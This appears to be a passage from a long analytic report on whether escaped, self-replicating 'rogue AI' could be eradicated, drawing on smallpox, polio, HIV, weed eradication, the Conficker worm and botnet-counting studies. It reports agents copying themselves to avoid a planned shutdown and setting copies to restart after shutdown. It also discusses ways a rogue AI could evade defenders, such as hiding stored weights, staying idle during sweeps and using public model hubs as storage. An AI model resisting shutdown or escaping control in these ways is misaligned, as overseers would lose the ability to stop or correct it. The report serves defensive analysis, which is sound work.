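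The problem persists ten years later. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) lists 66 vaccine-derived cases of all types worldwide for the first part of 2026, compared with 70 in the same part of 2025. Nearly all were in Africa. The current target for ending type 2 outbreaks is 2028, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Health workers now have a redesigned type 2 vaccine that is less likely to mutate back to a harmful form, and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative expects one Indian manufacturer alone to make 600 million doses a year (*Polio News*, 2026).

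*Should there be a World Health Assembly resolution for malaria eradication?* argues that planners learned the wrong lessons from smallpox. They allowed 12 years for polio because smallpox had taken 16 [sic: 1959 to the mid-1970s], and they relied on a live vaccine alone, although an inactivated vaccine, which cannot cause outbreaks, was available. The inactivated vaccine, however, costs more and requires injections. Geo News' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) reports that some experts doubt a disease with so few symptoms can be eradicated, while the polio program's leaders insist that eradication remains feasible.

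Defenders who sent out AI agents to hunt for rogue copies might face a version of the vaccine problem. An agent that can break into a hijacked machine and shut down a copy has many of the skills a rogue AI needs. If some of these agents escaped their operators' control, they would add to the inflow of rogue AIs.

### Small infestations and large ones

After the Hugging Face incident, Perrigo suggested in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (TIME, 2026) that invasive species could help people understand the risks of an AI escape. They are a better comparison than smallpox or polio in one respect, because an invasive species usually starts small, as an escaped AI would, and defenders may get a chance to remove it before it spreads. Smallpox and polio were already widespread when the eradication campaigns began.

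In 2002, Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined attempts to eradicate weeds in California. EPPO, the plant protection organization for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarizes their results. Eradication almost always succeeded when the infested area was about one hectare. It succeeded about 30% of the time between 1 and 100 hectares, and about 25% between 100 and 1,000 hectares. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success was unlikely beyond 1,000 hectares because costs rose so steeply. Most of the drop in success comes soon after the first hectare, so an attempt to eradicate a weed that has spread over 5 hectares may already be more likely to fail than succeed.

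Evidence from other pests supports this. EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) describes a study of 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. The study tested whether success depended on how quickly the campaign began, how far the pest had spread, how much biologists knew about the pest, or whether the campaign was on an island. Only the extent of the spread had a statistically significant effect. Acting early presumably helps mainly because the pest has had less time to spread.

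For software, that time could be very short. Suppose nobody removes any copies for ten days, the typical time to notice an intruder. If each copy makes a new one every four days on average, a single escaped copy becomes about 12. If each makes one a day, it becomes about 22,000. Defenders could probably track down a dozen copies one at a time, but 22,000 would require a campaign. The copying rate may therefore determine whether an escape is like an infestation of one hectare or of a thousand.

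A large population can be eradicated if it is easy to find. Western Australia eradicated a weed called kochia from a large area within about seven years, because officials knew where people had planted it and the plant was easy to spot. Smallpox was eradicated even though it had been present in 31 countries. Even a small population can be hard to remove if it is hidden. California began multimillion-dollar programs against the Mediterranean fruit fly in 1975, and experts have disagreed about whether the flies that keep turning up are new arrivals or survivors. The same dispute could easily arise over rogue AI. Two copies of the same weights are identical, so a copy that appeared after a clean-up might be one that defenders had missed or one that somebody had just started.

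### How rogue AI compares

Winter and Moss list six preconditions for eradicating a disease, agreed on at the same 1997 workshop as the definitions Dowdle reported. Rogue AI would probably meet fewer of them than polio does, but a lot depends on the hardware it needs. The table combines the last two preconditions, which concern priority and political commitment.

| Condition | Smallpox | Polio | AI that needs a data center | AI that runs on a home computer |
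|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reservoir | Met | Met for the wild virus | Met only if few people hold the weights | Met only if few people hold the weights |
| Good tools for finding cases | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Mostly unmet |
| Defenders can interrupt the spread | Met | Met in most countries | Plausible but untested | Doubtful |
| Lasting immunity | Met | Met after several doses | Unmet | Unmet |
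| Priority and commitment | Met from 1966 | Met, with less money | Depends on the damage | Depends on the damage |

Stored weights are the closest counterpart to an animal host. *Lessons and Benefits* rated the chance of eradicating yellow fever, which also lives in animals, as "nil given present technology". An open-weight model presents a similar problem, but defenders would have a much better chance against a secret model if a thief had the only stolen copy.

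How visible a rogue AI would be depends heavily on its size. A model that needs data-center GPUs runs on expensive equipment, and the equipment's owner can see who is paying and how hard the chips are working. But a rogue copy may look like any other customer running a model, so it has no sign as distinctive as the smallpox rash. Some agents will be conspicuous anyway. *Rogue AI Swarm Responds to Reporter's Questions* (Landymore, 2026) describes a swarm of rogue Chinese agents that a New York Times reporter interviewed, though agents that kept quiet would be harder to find.

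A copy on a home computer or a cheap gadget would be more like a symptomless polio infection, because the device might keep working normally. Barrett (2026), in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, reports that Anthropic's research suggests small models may be only months away from copying themselves across such devices. If that happens, the number of possible hosts would rise enormously, and most of their owners would not know what to look for.

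To stop the spread, defenders would need to respond faster than the copies multiply. Ring vaccination could keep up with smallpox, but *Lessons and Benefits* reports that it was not feasible against measles, which spreads much more easily and is harder to diagnose. Rogue AI looks more like measles, since agents can copy themselves in under an hour. But computer logs may record which machines a copy contacted, and a program could isolate all of them within seconds, creating an automatic ring. This would work best inside a few large data centers, where one company controls the whole network.

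Defenders would also have easier access to rogue AI in data centers than on home computers. A handful of companies and governments could shut down most of the suitable hardware, although rogue AI might survive in one uncooperative country, as polio has in Bannu, Pakistan. With home computers, defenders would depend on millions of owners.

Nothing gives a computer lasting immunity. The closest equivalent to a vaccine is a patch, a software update that fixes a particular flaw. Patches are in some ways better than vaccines, because a vendor can send one to machines around the world in hours at almost no cost. But a patch stops only attacks that use that flaw, and a skilled agent can look for another. Wide distribution also means that a faulty update can do widespread damage. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, recalls that a faulty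 update from a single security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in 2024.

High average coverage may not be enough either. In the Netherlands, where 96% of people had been vaccinated against measles, five cases in one school led to an outbreak of 2,961 cases because unvaccinated people were clustered in the same communities. Unpatched machines probably cluster too, for example among older models of a cheap device whose maker no longer issues updates.

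Political commitment may depend on how much harm people see. In the 1960s, governments in Brazil and parts of Africa gave smallpox a low priority because the local form was mild. Rogue copies that did little damage might also get a low priority, even if they were spreading and becoming more capable. People already disagree about the danger. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. She also reports the view of the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who says the agents in recent incidents did what their developers had trained them to do, in badly secured sandboxes.

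The workshop's list doesn't include whether the target can plan, because no virus can. A capable AI agent that saw a sweep coming might move to other machines or leave a few copies idle until it was over. The smallpox and polio campaigns offer little experience with a target that reacts to the campaign against it.

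## Stored weights and new model releases as sources of return

Even if defenders shut down every running copy, rogue AI could return from two sources. The first is the weights and agent instructions stored on disks, in backups and in public archives, which anyone with access can start again. The second is new model releases. Each time a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, somebody can use them to start a rogue lineage independent of the old one. Raising the removal rate reduces neither source, because it affects only running copies.

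### Files that nobody is running

A stored model uses no computing power and sends no traffic, so defenders who scan networks for suspicious activity will not find it. It also takes up little space. The 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade experiment fits on a cheap portable drive, and *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a model with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) compressed to 3.9 gigabytes. The smaller model runs on a laptop, and the report lists 633,000 downloads.

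The instructions and memory that make an agent behave as it does are smaller still, often a few pages of text. A rogue lineage could survive as that text and resume on whatever model it could reach. If a copied agent still relies on a closed model, the developer can stop it by cutting off access. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested mainly open models for this reason. But the text would survive the cutoff, and someone could load it into an open-weight model.

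Older model files can also be a source of return. Pan and colleagues tested 32 models, none newer than January 2025, and 11 of them set up a working copy of themselves on another device. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. The test was easier than Palisade's because the agents had legitimate access to the target and did not have to break in. Still, people have been able to download these models for almost two years.

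An agent might also leave copies behind on purpose. In some of the trials, agents working on an unrelated task copied themselves elsewhere, without being told to, after noticing that a person intended to shut them down. Nobody has reported an agent outside a laboratory storing its weights for later use, but an agent that can copy itself to another machine could presumably leave the copy switched off.

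### How large the reservoirs are

Hugging Face runs the main public hub for open models. The hub grew from 2.43 million public models to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, a gain of about 2,500 a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the company's summer report. Most of the models have nothing to do with rogue AI. Of all the models, 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads each, and where the size is known, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads.

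*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides a better measure, tracking about 1,500 leading open language models. Downloads of models from the United States, China and Europe reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. About three quarters of the tracked downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so roughly half a billion were of larger ones.

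Download counts are a poor guide to the number of copies. Automated test systems inflate them by fetching the same file repeatedly. But a company may also download a model once and install it on thousands of machines, and the counts leave out downloads from other hubs. Nobody records deletions, so the number of usable copies is unknown.

The threat from those copies depends on how often one starts a rogue lineage. Suppose a million usable files exist and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of becoming a rogue AI, which gives an average of one restart a year. If the reproduction number (R) is 1.25, a single copy has a 20% chance of founding a lasting population, so one restart would take hold every five years on average. If there were ten times as many files, or if their holders were ten times as careless, one would take hold every six months. With R below 1, no restart would last.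 These inputs are invented, but the example shows that a very large reservoir of files may be tolerable if restarts are rare and defenders are quick.

New supply is easier to measure because releases are public. The same *Release Report* covers fifteen notable open-weight models released over 29 days in June and July 2026. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a tracker of open models, recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, shortly after its release on September 4. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives 2.44 million downloads for a recent Nvidia model and 1.25 million for one from Meta.

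Users then modify what they download. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, made by further training, merging or other changes. By summer there were 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to the company's report as quoted by Constellation Research. By late November there were more than 170,000. Defenders who searched disks for an exact match to a known rogue model's file would miss every altered version of it.

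A rogue agent could use the hub as storage, since one more upload by an agent would not stand out. According to 凤凰网, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the hub's new repositories in September, presumably mostly for ordinary users.

### What happened after leaks and withdrawals

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download the files. BitTorrent users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so although Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub, BitTorrent had no central host to shut down. Within days a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version itself. Lambert and Brand counted 476 million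 downloads of Llama models by March 2026.

Withdrawal also failed when the developer acted quickly. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output, but users who had downloaded the files uploaded them again. A few months earlier, an employee of one of Mistral's customers had leaked one of the French company's models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and did not try to have the files removed.

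The most recent case involves a model closer to the ones that worry defenders. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had stripped out its safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks. Similar models stayed up, including others by the same person. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. Its rules forbid models designed for unauthorized access, but removing safeguards doesn't prove that purpose, and the developer of one removal tool says the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

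A takedown can still reduce the number of people who get a model. Alan Woodward, a security expert Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and giving everyone a version with the safeguards already removed. But according to research that Hugging Face cites, interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a takedown two months after release would be too late to stop most of the people who wanted a copy.

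### Smallpox in two laboratories

Smallpox also survived in storage, and it came back once. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with it in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, but investigators never established for certain how the virus reached her. She died in September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered, and health officials stopped the outbreak by quarantining and vaccinating contacts.

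WHO then pressed laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two acknowledged holders were left, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. This was possible because few laboratories had the virus, it was dangerous to keep, and hardly anyone had a use for it. Even so, the inventory was incomplete. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s.

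Open weights have none of these advantages, since holding them is legal, safe and useful. Even if defenders recovered the only stolen copy of a closed model, they would probably want to keep it to study how the rogue AI behaved and test ways of detecting it. Governments have repeatedly put off destroying the last smallpox stocks partly for this kind of research, and a defender's archive would need to be guarded in a similar way.

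Biology now also has a counterpart to new model releases. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought from a company. If somebody could do the same with smallpox, destroying both remaining stocks would not rule out its return.

### Why HIV returns when treatment stops

HIV is a closer parallel in another respect, because doctors can suppress it almost completely without removing it. Drugs stop the virus from infecting new cells and bring the amount in the blood below what standard tests can detect. But the virus inserts its genes into the DNA of immune cells, and some of these cells then rest for years. A resting cell makes no virus, so neither the immune system nor the drugs act on it. If the patient stops taking the drugs, some resting cells become active and the virus usually returns within weeks.

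The dormant cells disappear so slowly that drugs alone would take longer than a human lifetime to clear them, partly because infected cells sometimes divide and copy the viral genes along with their own. Researchers have tried to reactivate the dormant virus so that the immune system can destroy the cells, but have not shrunk the reservoir enough for patients to stop treatment. Stem cell transplants have cured a few people, but the procedure is too dangerous for anyone who does not need it for another disease.

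A quiet period can be mistaken for eradication. A child born with HIV in Mississippi in 2010 began treatment soon after birth and stopped at about 18 months. Doctors found no virus for more than two years and thought they might have cured her, but it came back. Rogue AI could likewise return from stored weights to a network with no running copies, perhaps after a much longer wait, because a file on a disconnected drive stays intact for many years.

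But the comparison with HIV also supports suppression. People who keep taking the drugs can live about as long as anyone else, and they do not pass the virus on through sex. Treatment mostly stops their reservoir from growing, because it prevents new cells from being infected, whereas anyone can add to the stock of weights by downloading another model. Unlike a dormant cell, though, a stored file cannot start itself, and it does not improve in storage. Old weights may be less dangerous once vendors have patched the flaws the model knows how to exploit, unless somebody trains the model further or gives it a better harness.

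### Who could close each source

No single organization could close all of these sources, and some are beyond anyone's reach.

| Source | Who could close it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights of a closed model | The developer and police, if they act early | The thief can share the file in hours |
| Public copies on a hub | The hub's owner | Users upload them again or use other hubs |
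| Open weights on private drives | Nobody | The holders are unknown, and most do nothing wrong |
| Files that a rogue AI has hidden | Storage companies, in part | Encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data |
| Future open-weight releases | Developers and their governments | Several countries would have to agree |

Governments have most influence over the last of these. In the United States, a draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe releases, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A more radical bill would require permits for work on advanced AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Wilkins (2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). A licensing law might face a constitutional challenge, since Vagle (2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating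 AI Model Weights*) considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech.

American law would reach only part of the supply. Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March, against 723 million of American ones. As of October, the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models outright and relied on narrower steps such as procurement limits (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Some Americans want more open releases, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for such releases. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so a law passed in 2027 would do nothing about the files people already hold.

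While new rogue AIs can still be started from available weights, wiping out one lineage cannot eradicate rogue AI, but it may still be well worth doing. An established lineage may have money, stolen passwords, hidden machines and notes on what worked, all of which a newcomer with the same weights would lack. Eliminating a lineage built on a stolen closed model would also remove a model that nobody could replace from public sources, at least until open models caught up.

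Those gains last only if new rogue AIs also fail, and each model release gives them another chance to spread. Cadotte compares this to a virus that spreads poorly in a new host but keeps crossing over from animals until one strain adapts. A hundred failed rogue lineages would therefore be weak evidence that the next would fail, especially if it ran on a better model.

### Acting when somebody starts a copy

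A reasonable reply is that a stored file harms nobody until someone or something runs it, and defenders can act then. They don't need to search every drive, just as doctors can prevent tetanus without sterilizing the soil. A running copy needs chips and electricity, and to spread it must contact other machines, all of which can leave traces. The number of stored copies hardly matters if defenders can reliably stop restarted ones before they multiply.

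But since a new rogue copy looks like any other user's model, defenders would have to recognize it by what it does next, such as breaking into machines or renting servers with stolen money. They would have little time to do this, because a lineage growing fast enough to reach 22,000 copies in ten days has about seven copies after two days.

The reply is therefore most convincing for models that need a data center. Even for those models, it supports suppression or elimination, not eradication, because defenders would have to keep watching for as long as usable files existed.

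## Conficker: a worm that was disabled but never removed

Whether defenders can settle for suppression depends on how much harm the surviving copies can do. In the well-documented case of Conficker, they did little harm. Conficker is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. It began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008 and soon infected millions. Within months, defenders had largely cut it off from its author, but removing it from the computers went far more slowly, and it is still spreading in old industrial networks in 2026.

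### A race for domain names

Conficker first spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks before the worm appeared. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to an estimate cited in the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 of the defenders. Later versions also spread through USB drives and weak passwords.

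The worm mostly waited for instructions. Earlier malware usually contacted a few dozen fixed domains, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker computed a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them. The worm's author could compute the same list and needed to register only one name on it to reach the infected machines, so defenders had to block all 250 names every day.

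Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists of domain names. In early 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group and began to register or block the names before the worm's author could use them. The group pointed names it controlled at sinkholes, which are servers that receive the worm's calls in place of the author's. Sinkholes send no orders, but they record the address of every machine that calls, so defenders can also use them to count infections.

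The author responded with new versions.

| First seen | What the new version changed |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | Original version, with 250 names a day |
| December 2008 | Spread by USB drive and weak passwords; disabled antivirus programs |
| February 2009 | Could receive updates without calling the listed names |
| Late February 2009 | 50,000 names a day; infected machines could update one another |
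| April 2009 | Installed programs that sent spam and sold fake antivirus software |

After the fourth version appeared, the Working Group had less than three weeks to go from blocking 250 domain names a day to blocking 50,000, with the cooperation of more than 100 countries. It mostly succeeded, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that small errors on two occasions in March let the attackers reach some of the infected machines. Nearly a million machines received the fourth version. Close to a million people then bought the fake antivirus software, at $50 to $100 each.

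After that, the worm's author seems to have given up. In April 2010, the security researcher Mikko Hypponen called what remained a "headless botnet" (Prince 2010, *Conficker*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. The Working Group considered its biggest success to be keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet, and its biggest failure to be leaving machines infected. A year after the worm appeared, 5 to 13 million computers still had it. Some members doubted that complete clean-up had ever been realistic.

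### Six years of clean-up data

Because the attackers had left and the patch was old, the number of infected machines then depended mainly on how fast people cleaned or replaced them. Asghari and colleagues measured this in 62 countries, using sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014.

The records list internet addresses, and one machine can have many addresses over time. German providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. Counting all the addresses seen in a week would therefore greatly overstate the number of infected machines in Germany. Asghari and colleagues instead averaged the number of different addresses recorded each hour. This misses machines that didn't connect in that hour, but still gives the right rate of decline if the share missed stays about the same. They left out India, where many customers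 shared an address, and Malaysia, where the data had gaps and swings lasting months. To compare countries of different sizes, they divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers.

Infections followed a similar course in each country, growing quickly, leveling off as the worm ran out of vulnerable machines, and then shrinking at a roughly constant percentage rate. Countries where the worm grew faster tended to have higher peaks, but growth was not faster in countries with faster broadband. Infections peaked around the end of 2010. By the hourly count, the median peak was 0.1% of broadband subscribers, with a range from 0.01% to over 1%.

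Asghari and colleagues fitted the decline to the formula He^(−γt), where H is the peak, t is the number of weeks since the peak, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, so infections fell by 37% a year. In the slowest countries they fell by about 23% a year, and in the fastest by more than 50%. Nearly a million machines still had the worm at the end of the study. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

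A net decline of 0.9% a week is very slow for a worm that was already disabled. If defenders removed rogue AI copies at that rate, each copy would last about two years on average and would need to make only one new copy in that time to keep the population from shrinking. The 0.9% somewhat understates how quickly people removed Conficker, because reinfections offset some of their work.

### Why national programs made no visible difference

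By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had programs to clean up botnets. Typically, a program collected the addresses of infected machines and sent them to internet providers, which were supposed to notify their customers. It also offered customers help through a website and sometimes a call center.

Asghari and colleagues found no clear evidence that these countries had slower growth, lower peaks or faster clean-up. They compared rates of decline in countries with and without programs and got a p-value of 0.54, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time if the programs had no effect. The German center opened only in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker had taken place. With so few programs, the test could also easily have missed a modest benefit, but a large one would probably have been visible.

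The programs targeted the right networks, since most infected machines belonged to customers of ordinary internet providers. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on, but providers may have ignored it because they thought a worm without a controller posed little risk. Two North American providers that did notify customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others soon caught the worm again. Still, both providers and Finland, which had been notifying owners since 2005, had comparatively low peak infection rates. Persistent work by providers may therefore help more than the comparison of national programs suggests.

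Software piracy mattered much more. Together with a country's general level of digital development, it explained 78% of the variation in peaks, after adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. A likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their copy. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates and clean-ups are among the strongest tools, and recommend delivering them to unlicensed copies too.

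Replacing old computers did not solve the problem quickly either. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it could infect. Owners of infected machines were apparently slower than others to upgrade, and less likely to install patches or respond to notices.

### What remains in 2026

Later counts are patchy and measure different things, so they don't show a trend. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports more than 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared. In 2017, the security firm Trend Micro counted over a million infections, according to CyberScoop. Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT, counted 565 addresses there in the first quarter of 2019, enough to make Conficker the city's third-largest botnet.

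If the median rate of decline had continued since 2014, about 3,000 machines would have the worm today. The true number is probably higher, because many of the remaining infections are on machines that are hard to clean. Carhart and Hoff (2026), who work at the security firm Dragos, report in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* that Conficker is still among the most common malware the firm finds in operational technology (OT), the computers that run industrial equipment. It is not unusual for the firm to find 10 to 70 different old infections at one site.

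Factories and power plants keep such computers for decades, often running versions of Windows that no longer get security updates. Even when a patch exists, installing it may require the equipment maker's approval and waiting for a shutdown that happens once or twice a year. Turning off the network functions the worm uses could leave operators unable to monitor or control their machinery. And after a clean-up, a contractor's laptop or USB drive can bring the worm back.

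Removal can also do more harm than the worm. In the blog post *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), Carhart says that some organizations handled these infections so badly that they almost went out of business. Carhart and Hoff therefore give owners three options: clean up immediately, wait for a planned shutdown, or formally accept the risk and monitor the worm without removing it.

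### Why people could live with the worm

Conficker lasted on ordinary computers partly because it used too little computing power and bandwidth to slow them down noticeably. It also blocked Windows updates and security companies' websites, which made it harder to remove for owners who did notice the infection.

Once the worm's author was gone, even professionals stopped giving it much attention. Jisc (2014), which runs the network for British universities, shut down its own Conficker monitoring because the threat was low and the system produced only a handful of alerts a day. It continued to pass on reports from other organizations.

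This was reasonable because the surviving copies had no controller and could not change their own code. They could keep spreading, but only by methods that defenders already understood. The worm's author had also used encryption to stop anyone else from taking over the botnet just by registering a domain name. Some researchers worried that a skilled group or a government could still take it over, but that would have required considerable effort.

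Keeping the worm disabled took continuing work, because infected machines never stopped trying to contact its domain names. Defenders had to prevent the worm's author from getting control of those names, and Asghari and colleagues recommended long-term support for sinkholes. A worm can survive the loss of its servers. Police seized those of another worm, Retadup, in 2019, but Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reports that it is now spreading new malware.

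Conficker was not harmless either, since a machine that still had it was probably open to other attacks. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker sinkhole records with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, over six weeks in late 2014. About 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap in machines may be smaller because addresses get reassigned, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%. Even 6% is high, given that each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers.

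In industry, the worm can overload aging computers and networks, so an infection that is tolerable on a home computer may not be tolerable in a power plant. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) examines a 2016 Conficker infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany. Carhart and Hoff say that the security firm Dragos has handled several cases in which old malware made Windows systems unstable and eventually disrupted operations. Robert M. Lee, the firm's chief executive, says that Conficker has done more damage to industrial organizations than China, Russia and Iran combined, though he has an interest in emphasizing such threats because Dragos sells protection against them.

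### How far the comparison holds for rogue AI

A sinkhole disabled Conficker because the worm depended on outside orders. A rogue AI that has its own weights can decide what to do next without them. Defenders could cut it off from its money or from other copies, but it would keep running and could look for a way around this, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. The closest match to a sinkholed worm is an agent that relies on a closed model, because the developer can cut off its access.

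A rogue AI could also rewrite its methods. Conficker improved only when its author released a new version, but every copy of a rogue AI might be able to write its own improvements. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that in two runs on a contained network, agents set up their copies to restart after a shutdown, although this was not part of the intended replication process.

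Conficker's first five months may therefore be a better guide to rogue AI than the years that followed. In those months, one new version multiplied the number of domain names to block by 200, and a couple of small mistakes gave the attackers access to part of the botnet. The later years show how slowly people clean up a threat that has stopped adapting, but they provide little evidence that people could safely tolerate a threat that still adapts.

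On the other hand, a rogue AI needs far more computing power than Conficker, which could run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer. A company whose GPUs were running a rogue copy would lose the use of expensive equipment and have good reason to investigate. Most of Conficker's victims had no such reason, since the worm did them almost no harm. Clean-up in data centers should therefore be much faster than 37% a year.

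This advantage will shrink if capable models can run on household devices, whose owners may ignore warnings, as many of Conficker's victims did. Manufacturers could still clean many of these devices through automatic updates, unless the rogue AI had turned the updates off, as Conficker did.

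## Counting a hidden population and certifying that it is gone

Defenders could count infections by the Conficker worm because every infected machine kept contacting their sinkhole servers. A rogue AI that has its own weights doesn't need to contact any server, so defenders would have to estimate the number of copies from the few they found. Without an estimate, they could not tell whether suppression was working. If their searches stopped finding copies, they would have to judge whether none were left or the remaining ones were well hidden.

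### Estimating a total from two partial searches

Ecologists estimate fish and bird populations with a standard method called capture-recapture. Suppose two teams use it to count rogue copies, searching the internet independently in the same week. One finds 400 copies, the other finds 300, and 60 are on both lists. The first team found 60 of the second team's 300 copies, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all copies, its 400 are 20% of the total, so there are about 2,000. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 400 × 300 / 60. The teams have found 640 different copies, so about 1,360 remain to be found.

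This works only if all copies are about equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies run on rented servers, where the first team finds 30% of them and the second 20%. Another 10,000 run on household devices, where each team finds 1%. The first team finds 300 + 100 = 400 copies and the second finds 200 + 100 = 300. About 61 copies are on both lists, nearly all of them on rented servers. The formula again gives about 2,000, but there are 11,000 copies.

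The teams could make a separate estimate for each kind of machine. That would give the right answer for rented servers, but the estimate for household devices would depend on a single copy that both teams found. If they happened to find two in common, the estimate would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, and if they found none in common, the formula would give no answer. Copies that neither team can reach would not affect any of these numbers.

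Some errors make the estimate too high. The teams can recognize a copy only by the machine it runs on, so if 30 of the 60 copies that both teams found had moved to new machines between the searches, the second team would have counted them as new, and the estimate would have doubled to 4,000.

Defenders may not want to leave 400 copies running while a second team looks for them. They could instead shut down the copies they find and estimate the total from how quickly the number found falls between sweeps. If one sweep removes 400 copies and an equally thorough one soon afterwards removes 320, each sweep is finding about 20% of the copies present, which again implies 2,000 at the start. But the first sweep tends to remove the copies that are easiest to find, so the second finds far fewer even if many well-hidden copies remain, and the estimate comes out too low.

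### How far off botnet counts have been

Estimates for a single botnet have differed by a factor of more than 20. *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All* (Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues, 2007) compared several ways of counting botnets that took orders through chat servers. The largest count was at least 450,000 when based on the IDs that infected machines used, and about 100,000 when based on internet addresses. Usually only a few thousand machines were online at once.

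Part of the gap comes from counting different things. A botnet's footprint is every machine infected at any time during the study, while its live population is the machines connected at one moment. For rogue AI, the live population would matter more for current damage and growth, while the footprint would show how many machines might still hold leftover files.

*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes an unusually accurate count by researchers who took over Torpig, a botnet that stole bank passwords. Infected machines reported to the researchers' server every 20 minutes, each with an ID usually derived from its hard disk. In ten days the researchers counted 182,800 machines, which had used 1,247,642 IP addresses, nearly seven times as many, mainly because internet providers keep reassigning them. More than three quarters of the machines had appeared within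 the first two days, but new addresses kept appearing at a steady rate, so anyone counting addresses would have thought the botnet was growing fast.

About 49,000 of the machines were online at a time. Over a single hour, the number of addresses was within about 1.3% of the number of machines, which supports the hourly method that Asghari and colleagues later used for Conficker. The researchers had registered enough domain names to keep control for three weeks, but after ten days the criminals regained control by sending the machines a new version of the software.

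Storm, a botnet whose machines passed messages directly to one another, was much harder to count. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues (2008), in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, found more than 900,000 IDs and 300,000 addresses on a typical day, but probably fewer than 40,000 infected machines. Other people studying or sabotaging the botnet added to the confusion. Somebody in Germany was flooding it with thousands of fake addresses. The researchers' own counting program used a new random ID for every message, so anyone else counting would over time have mistaken it for millions of infected machines.

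Researchers could reliably identify machines infected with Storm only because a programming mistake limited it to 32,767 possible IDs. Before that, they had tried to use behavior to distinguish infected machines from ordinary file-sharing programs on the same network. In one sample, 35% of the machines were infected. One behavioral test flagged 94% of them, and another flagged a single machine.

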